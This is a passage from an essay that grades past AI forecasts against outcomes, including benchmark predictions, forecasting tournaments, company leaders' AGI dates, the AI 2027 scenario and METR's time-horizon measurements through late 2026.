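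The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, which appeared on 30 June itself. Had the forecast been scored a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, it would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they would still have been badly wrong within days. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be, which hurt some forecasts. This limit can't fully explain the error, because Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group, about $2,500 for a forecast without it. The score of 50.3% was around their 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

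Steinhardt had thought the contestants were too bold, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. After the first year he registered his own forecasts. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the new MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th percentile of his. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. When their median was 72.5%, Steinhardt called it too low because combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Two good forecasts are weak evidence that people who followed the research closely could predict a year ahead.

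### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI and biosecurity or superforecasters, who had exceptional records of forecasting mostly geopolitical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title in an earlier research tournament, and their accuracy persisted over several years. In the 2022 tournament, participants made their own forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then forecast again.

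The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of the 172 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Four of those 38 concerned AI achievements. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
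|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, the superforecasters more so. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four depended on the same advances in language models. Some of the difference may also have come from knowing about recent results. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, even though Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts had heard about Minerva's result.

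Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So neither group consistently underestimated new technology. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that extended the current trend or predicted no change. Those rules had an advantage because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen.

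### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems over two days, worth 42 points. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs together scored 28, one point short of gold, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them. In July 2025 experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English and kept to the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, exactly enough for gold. The Olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers.

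In the 2022 tournament, participants had spread their probability for this achievement over future years. The superforecasters' median year was 2035, with 2.3% of their probability on July 2025 or earlier. The experts' median was 2030, with 8.6%. As a yes-or-no question about July 2025, this gives Brier scores of

(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835.

If 2.3% had been the true probability, the superforecasters' expected score would have been 0.023 × 0.977, or about 0.022. Their actual score was more than forty times worse.

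The Brier score differs only slightly between two forecasts near zero, even though the experts thought gold was nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The logarithmic score, which uses the same −ln *p* as language-model training, separates them more clearly, at 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts. Scoring the same question for each later year uses the rest of the distribution. The experts' Brier penalty falls to (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for 2030, while the superforecasters' doesn't reach 0.25 until 2035.

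Forecasts made closer to the event were much more accurate. In March 2025, the median forecast from 15 people answering Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was 21 November 2025. The two models that reached gold in July were not public at the time. DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November and reported a gold-level score on the same six problems.

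### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most respondents came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

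| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches a human expert | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
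| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Some respondents also gave ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the answer. About 81% of their ranges for the five benchmarks did, but only 58% of those for revenue. The starting figure for revenue was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, people who expected the fastest typical growth would have forecast too little revenue.

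The timing of the survey helped. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and roughly 10% too high after it. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overreacted more. In February 2025, the median of 15 forecasters there was 65.7%. The outcome was 40.7%, well below the range that held the middle half of their probability. The Metaculus estimate later fell to 42.4%.

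Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many had expected models to struggle to invent new weapons, but the higher weapons rating also covered useful help for people with basic training.

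The 2026 survey, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, closed on 25 January 2026. It asks about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and can't be scored until the year is over. Cotra finished third in the 2025 survey, but some of her forecasts for 2026 soon looked wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by early March her forecast for the length of software task a model could do already looked too cautious. She later thought her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed too, though on a closer look that case was more ambiguous.

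### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, with 339 experts, a group of superforecasters and members of the public. One of its questions was about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best model solved none of these problems without external tools when the benchmark came out in 2025. In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

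The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the answers. The experts' forecast for 2030 had come true almost at once. But a reader pointed out that the set held only 15 problems, so 14% means about two problems and 33% means five. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three. The forecast was clearly too low, but solving a few more or fewer problems would change the size of the error a lot.

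LEAP's experts also made two forecasts about mathematics that now look too cautious. In the panel's early surveys, 23% of the experts predicted that models would come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The panel thought it 60% likely that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize.

### Todd's scoring of October 2026

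In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow. He found company leaders mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks he would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd sat on the LEAP panel and included his own mistakes. Most of his figures hold up, with some qualifications.

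| Question | Forecast | Todd's outcome | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 | The 2025 figure is right; Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 | The institute gives 33% |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May; experts had said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5 |
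| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Press reports from the summer agree |
| Pace compared with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | Full pace | 70–90% | Its authors estimated 65%, then about 75% |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 | Mathematicians have not yet confirmed OpenAI's proof |

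Todd does not explain the 53% figure. It would fit eight problems out of 15, but it is also the *LiveCodeBench Pro* paper's score for medium problems. Either way, the forecasts were too low. The lower estimates for the scenario come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the check for software tasks comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

Todd's choice of questions matters more than these details, because he chose mathematics, programming and revenue, the areas where AI has advanced fastest, though he adds that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. His claim about "almost everyone" is also too strong. AI Digest's respondents got FrontierMath right for 2025 and overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and the small Metaculus group overestimated FrontierMath by 25 points. Todd made his own forecast several months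 after AI Digest's respondents made theirs, yet he predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% for a date a year after theirs.

The ranking of experts above superforecasters has better support, because the 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's comparison both favor experts. But the difference may be disappearing, since in spring 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on software tasks than its experts did. Company leaders are harder to rank because Todd judges them on public statements, often made without probabilities, so their rank depends on which statements are counted. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had marked three predictions by company leaders as misses and none as a hit, but it deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

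Todd's explanation for the underestimates is convincing. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast. He and many others therefore picked a figure between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

### Faulty tests and real work

A sceptic can accept these results and still object that models improve more easily on benchmarks than on real work. Developers know which tests people watch and can train their models for similar tasks. Test questions and answers may also end up in the training data, a problem called contamination.

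SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from real software projects, and a solution counts if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. A model that solved every task correctly, without knowing what the faulty tests required, might therefore score only about 84%. This probably explains why the 88% forecast by AI Digest's respondents was too high. A few weeks before the audit, Epoch AI was puzzled by the result and doubted that flawed questions were the reason, because earlier estimates had put their share at 5% to 10%.

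FrontierMath had more errors than its developer, Epoch AI, realised. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed 10%, but Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42%. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from a better test, which forecasters in 2025 could not have known. OpenAI also paid for the original problems and has access to most of the solutions. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5% of MMLU questions also contain errors.

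Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower a good model's score, but contamination raises scores by letting models repeat memorised answers. To measure memorisation, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new arithmetic problems in 2024 to match an older primary-school benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models hardly dropped. The Olympiad is good evidence because its problems were new in July 2025, so contamination can't account for the forecasters' worst miss.

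The objection does little to excuse the forecasters, because they were predicting a score and could allow for developers training towards the test, as some of AI Digest's respondents did. It matters more when interpreting the scores. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to use without further work, often because it lacked documentation or proper tests of its own.

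The commentator Richard Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement have been right, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who predicted a transformed world have not yet happened. Revenue is some evidence against him, because customers pay for AI only if they expect it to be useful, and forecasters underestimated revenue more than almost any benchmark. But high revenue is compatible with small effects on the whole economy. The finding that most people underestimated AI progress is therefore sound for test scores and sales, but it does not extend to how much work AI can take over from people.

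### Benchmark skill and AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.39). These results therefore give no reason to put more trust in the earlier dates. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

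AI Futures Project notes that the 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030. The inference is naive because two people can agree on every benchmark score for the next three years and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive if they disagree about what the scores measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that they leave out most of what a worker does.

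Benchmark forecasts are still somewhat useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. Anyone who predicted a late date because they thought models would not soon do advanced mathematics should now move it earlier, but people who based a late date on the difficulty of robotics, or on how slowly companies change, have learned much less from the same results.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be about 0.98 and 0.83. If he does not, their scores will be nearly the same, at 0.0001 and 0.0081.

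## Company leaders' dates and the AI 2027 scenario

Good benchmark forecasts don't give a date for AGI, but the leaders of AI companies often do. Their dates are among the earliest and get the most attention. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of very fast AI progress, opens with predictions from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom expected AGI within five years.

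Some of these statements can't be proved wrong because they set no latest date. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. A month earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" but might take longer. The claims below are firmer, though a few are still hedged.

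| Who, where and when | Claim | Deadline | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, *New York Times* interview, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, Twitter, May 2022 | "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" | 2029 | Open |
| Musk, X, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
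| Musk, interview with the fund manager Nicolai Tangen, April 2024 | AGI, meaning smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
| Musk, Davos, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, perhaps in 2026 and no later than 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights", likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met in mathematics |
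| Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a "generally well educated human" for an hour | August 2026 | Probably met, but without a direct test |
| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, by his account; missed elsewhere |
| Amodei, same event | AI may write "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2026 | Missed |
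| Anthropic, submission to the White House, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, Davos, January 2026 | Models might do most or all of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Open |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, Stanford, March 2024 | AI does well on every test people can think of, in five years | March 2029 | Open |
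| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Machines outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | End of 2026 | Met on exams |
| Aschenbrenner, same essay | "Strikingly plausible" that models can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |

Musk has the worst record. He forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such claims, rates this as only "mostly false", because models' abilities are so uneven that they are hard to compare with a person's. But three months after that deadline, the best model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which people could solve without training. That score is hard to reconcile with his forecast. By then Musk had moved the date to 2026 or 2027.

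Lists of failed predictions often include Altman's supposed promise of AGI in 2025. It comes from a November 2024 interview in which Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator asked what he was excited about for the coming year. Altman answered "AGI", then said he was more excited about having a child. He may have been joking, so the the answer doesn't belong in the table. His forecast of novel insights has held up well. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less on its own.

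That October, Amodei said his forecast about code was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he had not limited the forecast to those companies, and in February 2026 Google said AI agents wrote about half of its code.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is a much bigger claim, and Amodei's definition of the term is fairly demanding. The system must be smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work alone on tasks that take people days or weeks. Its developer must also be able to run millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it should have been more precise and included intermediate predictions. Redwood tries to make the forecast more precise and concludes that it will probably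 fail. A few months remain, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's human researchers still controlled its AI development.

Huang acknowledged that his forecast depends on who writes the tests. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a different standard, an AI that could start and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." He then said the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero.

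### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained his date in much more detail. He estimated that training computation grows about 3.2-fold a year and that better algorithms add another factor of 3.2, so effective computation grows about tenfold a year. He expected the models of 2027 to have between a thousand and a million times GPT-4's effective computation. He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to going from a preschooler to a clever high-school student, and he thought a second step of that size would produce something like an expert researcher.

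The first half of this argument has held up very well. Epoch AI puts the growth of effective computation at 10.7-fold a year, the same figure that revealed the error in Cotra's model. The second half is weaker because it assumes that more computation moves a machine up the stages of human education. The Knoxville tests showed that machines have not gained abilities in the order children do, so a model can be past the doctoral stage in mathematics but well short of it in choosing what to research.

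### Claims with and without a definition

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, includes the prediction "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. By Huang's March 2026 standard, AGI already existed when the report made this prediction, while Legg's standard requires a machine that can do every cognitive task people typically can. Nobody can score the prediction without choosing between these standards, and a choice made after 2027 would determine the result.

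By contrast, Victor Taelin, founder of the small software company Higher Order Company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. The definition was eccentric, but it was clear enough for everyone to agree that the forecast had failed.

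### OpenAI's two targets

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that the company might "totally fail". These are targets, so missing the second would not show that Altman had forecast badly.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's earlier announcement of the goal had not included a test, so OpenAI both chose the standard and judged whether it had met it.

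OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

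An agent that usually fails at a day's work can rarely do several days' work alone, so the claim to have an intern depends heavily on the words "under human direction". That is a reasonable description of an intern. The target for 2028 is a researcher, who also has to come up with ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that the agents still lacked "research taste", meaning a sense of which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

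GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first released model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if its effect is roughly that of giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The poll was tiny and respondents were judging their own company's product, but they were asked directly about the threshold.

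### How AI 2027 got to 2027

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025. By early 2026 they speed up its work on algorithms by 50%. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", and by the end of that year its systems surpass people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, and his colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would follow each one, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people.

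Kokotajlo and colleagues based the date for the superhuman coder mainly on METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since. They wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, then by March 2027 models could do software tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability.

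Most of this result comes from the speeding up. In March 2025, the best public model had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Doubling every four months gives six doublings in two years and a horizon of

15 minutes × 2⁶ = 16 hours,

or two working days. But suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. Fourteen doublings then take

4 × (1 − 0.85¹⁴)/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 24 months,

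and the horizon reaches about 4,100 hours, or two working years. The early data barely distinguish the two curves. By spring 2026 the 80% horizon was a little over three hours, which fits a steady doubling time of about four months. The authors expected later doublings to be quicker partly because a system that can plan a month's work already has most of the skills for planning a year's.

The scenario's other main input is an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computation, so a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the overall pace by only about a quarter. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed, but its algorithmic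 progress is only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing time and somebody has to decide which ones to run.

The title *AI 2027* has caused a lot of confusion because 2027 was the single most likely year for Kokotajlo and colleagues, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. As with Legg's log-normal curve, a long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely year. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) adds that the schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but he had moved his median later by publication.

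Writing a scenario one likely step at a time also tends to make it too fast. Suppose ten steps must happen in order, and each most likely takes two months but averages three because some drag on. Adding up the most likely times gives 20 months, but the sequence takes about 30 on average. The authors checked their scenario against separate forecasts, which reduces this problem, though it was still faster than their medians.

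Critics objected to more than the date. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. It also cites the risk specialist Malcolm Murray, who thinks AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true and that real-world inertia would delay complete change. The objection about inertia applies mainly to the scenario's later events, because the first steps all take place inside one company, which can change its working methods much faster than an economy can.

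Kokotajlo also had a good forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a similar scenario that anticipated models reasoning in written steps, American limits on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million.

### Marking the scenario

Unlike most of the company leaders, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published figures that could be proved wrong within months, and they later graded their own predictions. For each figure, they compared the real pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so on that measure real progress was about a third as fast.

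Lifland and Kokotajlo combined these results in February 2026 and put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. The results for individual measures varied a lot:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | A central path from their April 2025 model | 104% of that pace |

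The time-horizon result falls to 66% when measured against the graph that Kokotajlo and colleagues first published, but an error had made that graph's curve too steep. They also grouped the measures by category, because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computation and they didn't want one topic to dominate. Averaging all the predictions equally gives 75%.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the scenario. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. They had come to think that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed when writing, so the real world started well behind the scenario. Since then, the speedup had grown at a rate much closer to what they predicted.

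The authors graded the story's qualitative predictions separately and found most of them on pace. One exception was the race between companies, which was closer than they had expected. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, while the real top American company was ahead by two months at most.

The scenario takes 21 months to reach January 2027 and 33 months to reach the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power to grow more slowly after that and moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

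The pace then picked up. It was estimated at nearer 75% in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that, if METR is right, AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. That would put real progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

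Within a year, the scenario went from looking too fast to looking possibly too slow on its most important measure, partly because that measure is hard to estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold, and the low end of that range leaves little room for a large effect from AI.

### Incentives and unreleased models

Company leaders have reasons to give early dates, since a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and hire researchers more easily. Huang sells the chips these companies need, and Aschenbrenner started an AI investment fund the same year he published his essay. But money can't fully explain the dates. Hassabis has much the same incentives as Altman and Amodei and has usually given later dates. Kokotajlo's dates are among the earliest, yet he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though he expected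 this to cost him most of his family's wealth. In September 2026 Amodei also called for an industry-wide slowdown, which is hard to explain as marketing, although a slowdown that binds every competitor hurts a leading company much less than stopping alone.

Defenders of the company leaders reply that the leaders have seen better models than the public has. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic gives this some support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company had three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone would have been consistent with a single jump in early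 2026 and no lasting change of pace. He was surprised that so many people had not expected the finding, since staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's sceptical analysis of Anthropic's forecast, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Company leaders see models a few months early, which should help most with forecasts a few months ahead. Amodei's prediction about code was one of these, and his date was still too early for most of the industry. He probably knew better than outsiders what the next model could do, but he couldn't infer from that how quickly programmers elsewhere would use it. OpenAI had more control over its intern, which it was building and testing itself. For a date three or five years away, a leader with an unreleased model has only a slightly longer trend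 to extrapolate than everyone else.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what insiders report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the remaining evidence is weak, such as the informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. When METR timed experienced programmers in 2025, they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster.

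## How close the systems of late 2026 come to human-level competence

Programmers' own reports are weak evidence of how capable AI is, because some programmers have believed it made them faster when it slowed them down. METR's time horizons are better evidence because they are based on tasks that both people and AI systems have attempted.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

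P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
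|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's result) | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

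METR (2026) published the first five figures in January, when it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

The wide intervals at the bottom of the table reflect a shortage of hard tasks. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and by 2026 there were few left. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. According to Lee, David Rein of METR insisted that the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 figure was extreme.

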